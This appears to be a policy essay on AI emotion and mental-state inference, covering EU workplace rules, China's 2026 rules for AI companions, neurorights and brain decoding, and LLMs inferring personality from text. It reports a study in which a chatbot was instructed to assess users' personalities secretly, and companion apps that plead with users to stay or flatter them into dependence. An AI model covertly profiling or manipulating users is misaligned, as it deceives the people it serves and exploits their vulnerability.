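Suppose a camera checks an office worker at 1,000 moments, and she is angry in 100 of them. If she scowls in 30% of the angry moments and 5% of the others, the camera will record 30 scowls when she is angry and 45 when she is not. Software that treats every scowl as anger will be correct for 40% of the scowls and will miss 70 of the 100 angry moments.

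A result is generalisable if it holds for other people and situations. In much of the older research, participants looked at photographs of posed faces and picked an emotion from a short list. Participants agree less when they answer in their own words, and agreement is weaker in studies of small, remote societies than in studies of American students.

Later evidence mostly supports the review. In a 2021 meta-analysis, Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols found an average correlation of 0.30 between the emotions people reported and the facial expressions that theory predicts for them, so the two share only about 9% of their variation. The correlation was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise.

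Alan Cowen and colleagues reported a more favourable result in the same year. They used software to identify 16 kinds of facial expression in six million videos from 144 countries. In all 12 regions they compared, particular expressions tended to accompany similar occasions, such as weddings or fireworks. This is good evidence that facial expressions are related to the occasion. But the software had learned its labels from English-speaking raters in India, and nobody asked the people in the videos what they felt. A pattern across millions of videos also doesn't make it safe to judge an individual worker in a meeting.

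Barrett and colleagues reviewed evidence about faces, but the ban also covers voices. Pitch and loudness show fairly well how agitated someone is, but much less well whether the agitation is anger, fear or excitement. A system that also used the person's words, situation and usual manner might do better than one limited to a face or a voice. The philosopher Einar Duenger Bøhn, interviewed in the University of Oslo's *Is it acceptable for AI to read your emotions?*, notes that many people call emotion recognition a pseudoscience and that current tools use very simple models. But Bøhn thinks such systems could eventually become very good, particularly when a user has a close relationship with an app.

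So the scientific reason for the ban could weaken, and it doesn't explain why the ban covers employees but not customers, whose faces are no easier to read. The concern about power explains the difference, and it gets stronger as the technology improves. A manager whose software correctly detects that an employee despises the new strategy can do the employee more harm than one whose software only guesses.

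### Why an employee's consent is doubtful

The GDPR requires consent to be freely given. In guidelines from 2020, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded that employees can seldom refuse their employer without fearing the consequences. It advised that consent can't justify most handling of employees' data.

Regulators had applied similar reasoning to emotion recognition before the AI Act existed. In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank, which had used AI to analyse emotions in customer-service calls, and ordered it to stop. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority held that the bank had to weigh its employees' interests separately from its customers', because employees are in a subordinate position.

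Consent would be a problem even with a well-meaning employer. Suppose a manager asks fifty workers to let software score their voices, and promises that nobody will suffer for refusing. The thirty who usually sound cheerful have little to lose, so they agree. The manager can now guess that the other twenty include most of the unhappy workers. The more cheerful of those twenty would rather agree than be taken for the unhappiest, and once they do, the few who still refuse look even worse. Eventually, refusing is almost the same as admitting to being unhappy, even though nobody has pressured anyone.

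When one worker agrees to emotion recognition, it becomes harder for her colleagues to refuse. This helps to answer the objection that the ban is paternalistic. It would be hard paternalism if it protected only the worker who knowingly agrees, but it also protects her colleagues. The ban is therefore more like a minimum wage, which stops workers from undercutting one another as well as protecting each of them from a bad bargain.

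The argument from power is a problem for the Commission's reading of the ban, though, because a worker is no freer to refuse when the software analyses her messages instead of her face. In the Commission's favour, people choose their words but have much less control over a trembling voice, so analysing the voice reveals more that they did not choose to share. That justifies treating biometric inference as worse, but not leaving inference from text out of the ban.

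### Alienation and other people's norms

*Don't go reading my emotions* (2025), a paper in *Philosophical Psychology*, describes two further harms. One is alienation from our own emotions. Suppose software rates a call-centre worker's voice as impatient when she feels only rushed. If the score affects her bonus, she will learn to speak in a tone that scores well, and after a year she may trust the score more than her own sense of how she feels.

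Employers made demands on workers' feelings long before AI. In *The Managed Heart* (1983), the sociologist Arlie Hochschild described an airline that trained its flight attendants to feel warmth towards passengers as well as show it, and argued that this work can estrange people from their own feelings. Software makes the demand more constant because a program can score every call, while a supervisor might listen to only a few a month.

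The other harm, which the paper calls emotional imperialism, occurs when a dominant group imposes its emotional norms on a marginalised group and treats that group's own norms as deviant and inferior. An autistic worker with a flat voice may be friendly, but a program trained to recognise friendliness in other people's voices could mark him down on every call. He would then have to imitate those voices or accept a lower score.

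Some evidence suggests that commercial software has had such biases. In 2018, Lauren Rhue ran photographs of professional basketball players through two emotion-recognition programs. Both attributed more negative emotions to Black players than to white players, and one rated Black players as angrier even when both groups smiled equally. The programs are old, and human supervisors have the same prejudices. Researchers can at least measure a program's bias, as Rhue did. But a popular program can affect many more workers than a prejudiced supervisor, because every call centre that buys it applies the same standard.

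*Don't go reading my emotions* also accepts that emotion AI can help people recognise and regulate their own feelings and understand other people's. Both harms seem less likely when the user has chosen the tool, is the only one who sees the results and can ignore them. The smartwatch fits this description better than the employer's dashboard, so the argument supports roughly the line the EU has drawn between work and private life.

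### What survived from China's draft

The Chinese rules regulate a type of service rather than a type of data. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued them as Interim Measures in April 2026. The final text, available in Japanese translation as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), covers services that imitate a human personality and offer the public continuing emotional interaction through text, images, audio or video. Customer-service bots, work assistants and educational tools are exempt if they don't involve such interaction.

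The December 2025 draft would have required much closer attention to users' minds. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes the draft's main duties, several of which changed.

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading users' minds | Assess users' emotions and dependence | Promptly identify safety risks that users face |
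| Extreme emotions | Intervene | Calm the user and encourage them to seek help |
| Dependence | Intervene, for example with reminders | Remind the user prominently that the replies come from AI |
| Self-harm | A human takes over the conversation | Intervene, for example by offering help, and alert a contact |
| Training on chats | Each user's consent | Separate consent, for sensitive personal information only |

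The rules no longer expressly require companies to assess users' emotions. Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, nevertheless reported that they require platforms to detect emotional distress. This overstates the wording but fairly describes the effect, because a company can't calm users in extreme moods without some way of noticing them. The safety assessments that companies must file also have to cover how they identify users in extreme states. A company no longer has to continuously estimate every user's emotions, but it would be taking a risk if it never checked for extreme states.

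The human takeover has also been dropped. Singer and Sheehan had called it logistically complicated, and cited the scholar Jeremy Daum's warning that a stranger suddenly joining a conversation the user thought was private could make things worse.

The duty to alert other people, however, seems to have grown. The draft required emergency contacts for children and older people. Under the final text, companies must ask users in general for necessary details such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact. They must alert that person if a user clearly shows signs of a life-threatening crisis, or if they discover that a user is facing or has suffered a major financial loss. Read literally, this requires a company to alert a man's emergency contact if he tells his AI companion that he has lost his savings on shares. ChatGPT's alerts to a trusted contact, by contrast, are optional and cover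 only self-harm.

The consent rules are stricter for sharing chats than for training on them. A company may not give users' chats to a third party unless the law provides for it or the person with rights over the data has clearly agreed, and it must let users copy and delete their chat history. To train on chats, it needs separate consent only for sensitive personal information. Singer and Sheehan had predicted the government would soften this part of the draft, since nearly all AI companies train on their users' conversations. The restrictions apply to "interaction data", which may not include a company's own conclusions about a user, such as a score for how dependent she has become.

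The Measures also cover conduct that California's companion law does not. Companies may not flatter users to the point of dependence, or make replacing users' social lives a goal of the service. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them. This would rule out the pleas to stay that researchers found in popular American apps when users said goodbye.

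In Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), the law dean Chen Liang expects the rules to turn companies away from maximising engagement. The fines alone are unlikely to do that, since the largest is 200,000 yuan, about $30,000 according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). By comparison, companies that break the EU's emotion ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the Chinese authorities can also order a service to stop.

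### Whether a company should have to look

The argument for a duty to detect distress is that a company can't notice a user in trouble if it isn't allowed to look for signs of distress, and the user may have told nobody else. Bøhn mentions suicide prevention as one possible use of artificial emotion recognition.

In *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (Legal Affairs Reference, 2026), Xin Yanyan of the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance similarly says that companies with some social responsibility for their users will inevitably have to pay attention to users' conditions and sometimes intervene. Xin adds that how to balance protecting users with respecting their autonomy is still an open question.

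However, a company has to examine every user to find the few in danger, and most of its alarms will probably be false, for the same reason as with ChatGPT's alerts. A duty to detect also gives the company a legal reason to build profiles that it could use to time its offers for when people feel worst. China's rules forbid psychological manipulation, but the company will still know when users are vulnerable, and an outsider would struggle to prove how it timed an offer.

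A duty to detect users' emotions therefore needs a strict limit on what else the company may do with its findings. The EU already has such a limit for its exception allowing emotion recognition for workplace safety, as the Commission's guidelines forbid using the data for any other purpose. The Chinese Measures are much vaguer, requiring only that companies protect privacy while they identify risks, but China's general privacy law also restricts new uses of personal data.

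It would also help to distinguish responding to distress that users express from searching for distress they haven't mentioned. If a woman writes to her AI companion that she wants to die, the company can tell that something is wrong without any hidden inference, and a companion that carried on flirting would be hard to defend. Searching her voice and typing for unstated distress is far more intrusive and less reliable. The final Chinese text partly follows this distinction, since it requires a company to alert someone about a danger to life only when the user clearly shows it.

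A badly drafted duty to detect users' distress could give companies a reason to switch emotion recognition off. According to Singer and Sheehan, Hong Yanqing, a Chinese legal scholar who helps draft technical standards, proposed three signs of emotional interaction: emotion recognition is switched on, its results affect the replies, and the chatbot has a structured empathetic style. Any two would bring a conversation under the rules. A warm and attentive companion with emotion recognition switched off would have only the third, so its maker could avoid the duty.

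The European ban on emotion recognition is less of an obstacle to noticing distress than it may seem. It doesn't apply to an AI companion that someone uses at home or, on the Commission's reading, to written text. It does apply to employers, but they have a legal duty to protect their workers' health and other ways of finding out that someone is struggling.

### A distressed call-centre worker

Suppose a woman takes calls for an insurer, and a man shouts at her until her voice begins to shake. The insurer has software that analyzes both voices and can score anger and distress.

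If the insurer's call handler works in Lyon, the insurer can't legally use the software to score her voice, even if she agreed to it when she took the job. Wanting to know when to give her a break doesn't exempt the insurer either, because stress monitoring isn't a medical purpose. The insurer may score the caller's voice if it tells him, and pass him to a supervisor when he gets angry. But it has to make sure that the software isn't also tracking her, which is hard. If the software records that her callers end up angrier than her colleagues' callers, the insurer has a rough measure of how she is coping without having analysed her voice.

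The insurer could also transcribe the call and search the employee's words for signs of distress, such as "I can't do this any more". Inferring distress from the transcript seems to fall outside the ban. The GDPR would still apply, and the Act's high-risk rules for software that monitors employees would eventually apply too.

A simple alert for shouting on the line would probably be lawful, because detecting a raised voice isn't the same as inferring an emotion. It may also be the best option, since it flags a bad call without assessing the worker's state of mind. Giving everyone ten minutes off after an abusive call would need no AI. The ban does have a drawback, because her distress could go unnoticed if she hides it well and nobody asks how she is. But a manager who had her distress scores could also use them when choosing whom to make redundant.

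If she works in Chengdu, the Interim Measures don't cover the software that scores her voice for her employer, because it doesn't offer emotional company to the public. They therefore neither forbid the scoring nor require anyone to act on the score. China's Personal Information Protection Law still applies, but it lets employers handle personal data without consent when they need it to manage staff under lawful workplace rules. She might argue that the insurer doesn't need her distress score to manage its staff.

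That evening she tells a companion app about the call. In Chengdu, the Measures now apply to the company behind the app. If she shows extreme emotion, the app must calm her and encourage her to seek help. If she clearly shows that she may harm herself, the company must intervene and alert her emergency contact. The company may not pass the chats to the insurer unless she clearly agrees, but the Measures don't deal with an insurer that makes her agreement a condition of the job.

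In Lyon, the AI Act requires the companion's maker to ensure that the user knows she is talking to AI, unless that is obvious, and whoever runs the app must tell her if it reads emotions from her voice. The Act doesn't require anyone to respond if she types that she wants to die. A narrow duty to respond would be a sensible addition for companion apps, because she went to the app to talk about how she feels, whereas she went to work to answer the telephone.

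## The same inference from brain signals and from text

European law treats an emotion inferred from a worker's voice more strictly than the same emotion inferred from her messages. Some other laws make a similar distinction for brain data. To test that distinction, Horiuchi imagines an employer who receives a score rating a job applicant as emotionally unstable. Software calculated the score from brain signals recorded by a wearable device in one version, and from the applicant's writing and old online posts in the other. Horiuchi keeps everything else the same, including the score's accuracy, who receives it and what they use it for.

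### The applicant in Chile, California and Colorado

In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to require special legal protection for brain activity and the information derived from it. The headset score plausibly counts as derived information, but the text score doesn't, so to challenge the text score the applicant would have to rely on her general rights to privacy and psychological integrity.

By late 2025 four American states had passed laws protecting neural data, according to Health Tech World's *Unesco adopts global standards on neurotech ‘wild west’*. California's law covers information that comes from measuring the nervous system and expressly excludes information inferred from anything else. It therefore covers the headset's raw signals, but it is less clear whether it covers a score calculated from them. It does not cover the score inferred from text, although California already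 treats inferences about people's psychology as ordinary personal information, which they can ask to see.

Colorado's amendment to its privacy act protects neural data only if somebody uses it, or intends to use it, to identify a person. An employer that already has an applicant's name doesn't need her neural data to identify her. The act also doesn't count job applicants as consumers, so the amendment probably wouldn't help her, whether the employer draws the inference from brain signals or from text.

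### The Emotiv ruling

Chile's Supreme Court applied the new protection in August 2023, in a case against the American company Emotiv. Emotiv sells a headset called Insight, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG), and advertises it as able to detect states such as stress and excitement. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had helped initiate the constitutional amendment, used an Insight and then sued the company.

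The headset sent brain data to a cloud service, where Emotiv could use it for research unless users opted out. BusinessLIVE's *Hands off my brainwaves* (2023) reports Emotiv's defence that users had signed consent forms and that it anonymised the data before any research. Girardi replied that he had never given permission for his data to be used in research.

The court found that Emotiv had violated Girardi's integrity and privacy, and ordered it to delete everything it had stored about his use of the device. It also told the health and customs authorities to make sure the headset complied with Chilean law. In 2024 the health authority concluded that Insight was not a medical device, because Emotiv didn't market it for diagnosis or treatment. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* points out that this leaves no clear regulator for the scores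 and profiles that such headsets produce. As of April 2026, a bill with detailed rules had passed the Senate but was still before the Chamber of Deputies.

Lawyers disagree about how much the new right contributed. Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino (2024), in *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity*, argue that people need "neurorights" that go beyond data protection. Others think ordinary privacy law could have supported much of the result. The facts favour the second view. Girardi complained that a company had kept intimate data for a purpose he hadn't agreed to, and a user of an online diary could make the same complaint.

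### Whether the brain deserves its own rules

Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed several neurorights in 2017. Mental privacy is a claim to control who learns what is in one's mind. Mental integrity is protection against others altering or harming one's mind without permission. Cognitive liberty is the freedom to use technology on one's own mind or to refuse it.

The case for special protection rests largely on what brain devices can do. An implant requires surgery and can't simply be taken off. A headband worn for hours keeps recording brain signals whatever its wearer is thinking about, whereas the applicant at least chose the words she posted. Some devices also intervene. In what engineers call a closed loop, an implant might detect signs of low mood, adjust the current it sends into the brain, and then measure again. If the inference is wrong, the device may change how the patient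 feels before anybody can check it, which a text score can't do.

But not every device that reads brain signals has these features. A headband worn for ten minutes at an interview isn't invasive, doesn't record continuously and doesn't intervene. A phone can monitor its owner all day without recording brain signals, and in 2024 Brunilda Balliu and colleagues used data that phones collect in the background to predict changes in the severity of people's depression.

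Brain signals also need as much interpretation as other evidence. In 2006 the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack calculated how strongly activity in Broca's area, a region known for its role in language, suggests that a person is doing a language task. If the chance was 50% beforehand, seeing the activity raised it only to 69%, because other tasks activate the area too. A law that treats such data as the contents of a mind could lead people to mistake a weak inference for a fact.

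### Whether decoding needs cooperation

The case for separate rules on brain data would be stronger if machines could read thoughts that people were trying to keep private. But the most successful language decoders work with willing users. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that turn attempted speech into sentences for people with paralysis.

Decoding is much less accurate without surgery. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) used MEG to decode words that people had heard or read. Accuracy was 22.3% when the system decoded words together and 9.5% when it decoded them separately. The system was given the time of each word, and the paper warns that such methods can also leak each word's duration, a clue that doesn't come from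 the brain. *Technical Report MEG2text* (2026) describes a current benchmark built on more than 100 hours of recordings, in which the decoder only has to rank fifty candidate words.

*Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) reports that decoders do markedly worse on inner speech than on language that people hear or see, and that EEG, which consumer headsets use, has done far worse than MEG. In one study with a five-word vocabulary, decoders identified silently read words 30% to 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The useful signal came from the visual cortex, so the decoders may have detected the sight of the word more than the thought of it.

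In 2023, Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues tested whether people could resist having their brain signals decoded. After about 16 hours of training on each person in a brain scanner, their decoder could recover the gist of stories that person heard. It failed when participants silently named animals or told themselves a different story, and decoders trained on other people's brains did little better than chance. Tang and Huth have since cut the training to about an hour, so the need for long sessions now protects people less.

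Decoding from implants may be harder to resist. In 2025 Erin Kunz and colleagues decoded inner speech from electrodes in the brains of people with paralysis. They could also detect some numbers that participants counted silently, even though nobody had told them to say the numbers inwardly. One safeguard they tested requires the user to think a password before decoding starts.

Decoders of mental pictures have similar limits. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026) reports best scores of 78% and 83%, but the decoders were choosing between two options over repeated trials, and cooperative people were imagining things the researchers had specified. The review concludes that reconstructed images aren't suitable as evidence of what someone remembers or intends.

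None of this protects the job applicant much. The employer's software only has to detect a pattern that its maker claims is linked to emotional instability, not decode her inner speech. She will sit still and follow the instructions because she wants the job, so the employer can get her cooperation without her valid consent. The text score doesn't require her cooperation at all, because she wrote the posts years ago.

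### What a model can infer from her posts

In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the last 200 Facebook status updates from each of 1,000 people who had completed a personality questionnaire. The models' ratings correlated with people's own ratings at 0.29 on average. For neuroticism, the trait closest to emotional instability, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.29, and both models rated people as more neurotic than they rated themselves.

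Suppose an employer rejects the fifth of applicants with the highest inferred neuroticism scores. With a correlation of 0.29 between inferred and self-reported scores, and if both follow a bell curve, about 33% of those rejected would be in the most neurotic fifth according to their own answers. Rejecting people at random would give 20%. The inferred scores are therefore better than chance, but about two-thirds of the people rejected would not be in the group the employer meant to exclude.

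Newer models have not consistently done better. Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025), in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro together to infer personality from the posts of 1,214 Italians, and found correlations from 0.18 for neuroticism to 0.31 for openness. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5 mini to rate people from interview transcripts, and its neuroticism scores were unrelated to people's own scores. They then trained the older GPT-4.1 mini on transcripts paired with questionnaire scores. For people who weren't in the training data, the correlations were 0.40 to 0.42 for neuroticism and up to 0.72 for conscientiousness. An employer whose staff had taken personality tests could try training a model the same way.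 Even with a correlation of 0.42, about 61% of the rejections in the example would be mistaken.

Both studies used questionnaires with only two items per trait, which makes any model look worse. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) had more success with recordings of people's passing thoughts and daily video diaries. Seven models' scores agreed with people's own ratings at least as well as friends' and relatives' ratings typically do. The University of Michigan announced in *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell* that AI may understand people better than those closest to them, but acknowledged further down that the study hadn't tested this directly.

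How a system obtains text can matter as much as which model analyzes it. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) had 566 people exchange 15 messages with a chatbot based on GPT-4. When the chatbot acted as an ordinary assistant, its later ratings of people's personalities had an average correlation of 0.12 with their own ratings. Other participants talked to a chatbot instructed to assess their personality and "under no circumstances let them know you are evaluating them". The correlation rose to 0.44, and these participants found the conversation about as pleasant as did those whose chatbot was only getting to know them. An employer could present such a hidden assessment as a friendly chat before the interview.

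Conversations can also reveal much more than personality. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reports that, in the most extreme case, a model correctly inferred 15 of 21 personal attributes, some of them clinical, from a single conversation. Current evidence therefore gives little reason to protect the applicant from a ten-minute headset reading but not from a model that reads her messages.

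### UNESCO's recommendation

UNESCO adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* in November 2025. It offers guidance for national policy but is not binding (UN News, 2025). Besides neural data, it covers non-neural data from which someone could infer mental states, and gives eye movements, heart rate and skin conductance as examples. The applicant's posts seem to fit this description too, although they aren't bodily measurements.

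Governments should require an explicit opt-in or a legal basis before anyone collects, processes or shares such data, except in life-threatening emergencies. An organisation with another legal basis therefore wouldn't have to ask for consent. The guidance is stricter about work, where any use of neurotechnology should be voluntary, workers should help to decide on it, and each should be able to withdraw at any time. Employers also shouldn't use neural data, or other data that reveal mental states, for purposes their workers haven't agreed to.

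Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* reports that UNESCO also wants governments to ban manipulative uses of neural data in recommender systems and any use of neurotechnology for marketing during sleep. But UNESCO relies on consent at work, whereas the EU has decided that consent isn't enough for emotion recognition there. UNESCO also recommends rules that get stricter as risks increase, but it doesn't specify the levels.

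### Horiuchi's seven questions

Horiuchi proposes levels of that kind. The scheme has seven questions, asked in a fixed order. Horiuchi applies only questions 1 and 4 to the hiring case, so the other answers in that column are based on the definitions. The diary is a phone app that reads a few lines a woman types each night and labels her mood.

| Question | Score used in hiring | Private mood diary |
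|---|---|---|
| 1. Does technology produce something treated as evidence about an identifiable person's mind? | Yes | Yes, if the app infers her mood |
| 2. Does a system use such an inference to intervene on the person without consent? | No | No |
| 3. Is the inference, or how it is obtained or used, hidden from the person? | Often for old posts, less easily for a headset | No |
| 4. Does it affect a major decision, such as one about work, insurance or health care? | Yes | No |
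| 5. Would refusing cost the person something important, with no equivalent alternative? | Yes, if the employer insists on the score | No |
| 6. Is there an added risk, such as invasive or continuous recording, exposure of a sensitive attribute to others, or a vulnerable person? | Probably, since the employer sees the score | Not if she is well and the app reads only what she types |
| 7. Could acting on it cause a serious error that is hard to reverse? | Possibly | Unlikely |

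If the answer to question 1 is no, the scheme doesn't apply. It wouldn't cover a diary that only stores what the woman writes, or a heart-rate monitor that never labels her anxious.

A presumptively prohibited practice is forbidden unless whoever wants to use it can prove a lawful and necessary exception. A practice falls into this category if the answer to question 2 is yes, meaning that the system acts in a closed loop and could override or redirect someone's body, treatment, communication or important choices. It also falls into this category if it meets three other conditions. It must be hidden (question 3) or hard to refuse (question 5). It must concern a "core attribute", such as mental health, religion, political commitment or a personality trait that reveals a vulnerability. And it must either affect a major decision (question 4) or manipulate the person by exploiting a weakness the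 system has inferred.

Everything else goes into one of three tiers, each adding to the duties of the one below. Tier 1, the minimum, requires the provider to explain what the system infers and how uncertain that is, let people delete the results and stop the inference, and share nothing by default. A yes to question 6 leads to Tier 2, which also requires explicit and renewable permission, evidence that the inference works for different groups, and a way to correct it. A yes to question 4, 5 or 7 leads to Tier 3, which adds independent review and tests of the system in actual use. In cases like hiring, Tier 3 also requires a person with authority to overrule the score and, where feasible, an equivalent route that doesn't use the score.

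Horiuchi puts both hiring scores in Tier 3, but the scheme's own rules often seem to forbid them. If the employer scores the applicant's old posts without telling her, the text score would be presumptively prohibited, because the practice is hidden, affects a major decision and infers emotional instability, which looks like a core attribute. The headset score might stay in Tier 3 if she knew its purpose and could ask to be assessed in another way. The text score would then be treated more strictly than the headset score, which reverses the priority in the neural-data laws. If the employer turned away everyone who refused to be scored, both scores would be prohibited.

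The mood diary belongs in Tier 1, and would stay there if the woman used an EEG headband for five minutes instead of typing. If she used the diary while being treated for depression, her health could move it to Tier 2. If the diary sent her moods to an insurer that used them to set her premium, it would be in Tier 3, or prohibited if the insurer hid this from her.

### How well the scheme would work

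The scheme is one author's proposal, and nobody has tested it. Horiuchi describes the thresholds as provisional and accepts that evidence might support two or four tiers instead of three. A useful first test would be to give regulators the same twenty cases and see how often they agreed. They might disagree about the hiring case, for example, because its classification depends on whether emotional instability is a core attribute and on how much a person must stand to lose by refusing.

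The border between the lower tiers is also vague. Horiuchi's examples put an app for reflecting on one's mood in Tier 1 and "ongoing mood inference" for voluntary health support in Tier 2, but many people use a mood diary for both purposes.

The scheme's main strength is that it covers harmful practices that narrower laws miss. A company can't escape it by switching from brainwaves to text, or by calling a neuroticism score "retention risk". It also applies before an employer makes any decision. Suppose a firm scores a million people from their posts and sells the results to employers. A ban on using such scores in hiring would have to be enforced against each employer, whereas Horiuchi's rules would also cover the firm that produced the scores. The firm would have to record how it obtained each score, so an employer could see, for example, that a score came from a chat about a bereavement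 and is weak evidence of how the person behaves at work.

The simpler alternative is to regulate only harmful actions, such as manipulation and the secret profiling of applicants. Horiuchi calls this the most serious rival to the scheme, and accepts that it should take priority wherever a law can define the harmful act and make someone responsible for it. This sensible concession narrows the scheme's role, mainly to controlling scores that companies store and pass on before anyone has used them.

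The scheme would burden some ordinary conversation, despite Horiuchi's efforts to prevent this. It exempts people's unaided judgements of one another, next-word prediction, and personalisation based only on what a user chose or did. But it covers even a temporary inference that guides a system's next action, so it would seem to cover an assistant that infers that a user is lonely and answers more warmly, at least if she is logged in. If this falls into Tier 1, the company might need only a general notice and some settings, though it may be hard to build a setting that stops a language model from responding to a user's mood. If the user is a teenager, the same reply could fall into Tier 2, and the company would need explicit permission and evidence of accuracy.

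An exemption could avoid much of this. It would cover inferences that the system uses only to answer the current message and then discards, as long as a separate rule still banned manipulation. The assistant could then respond to a user's sadness without special permission, but would need that permission to record that she was sad.
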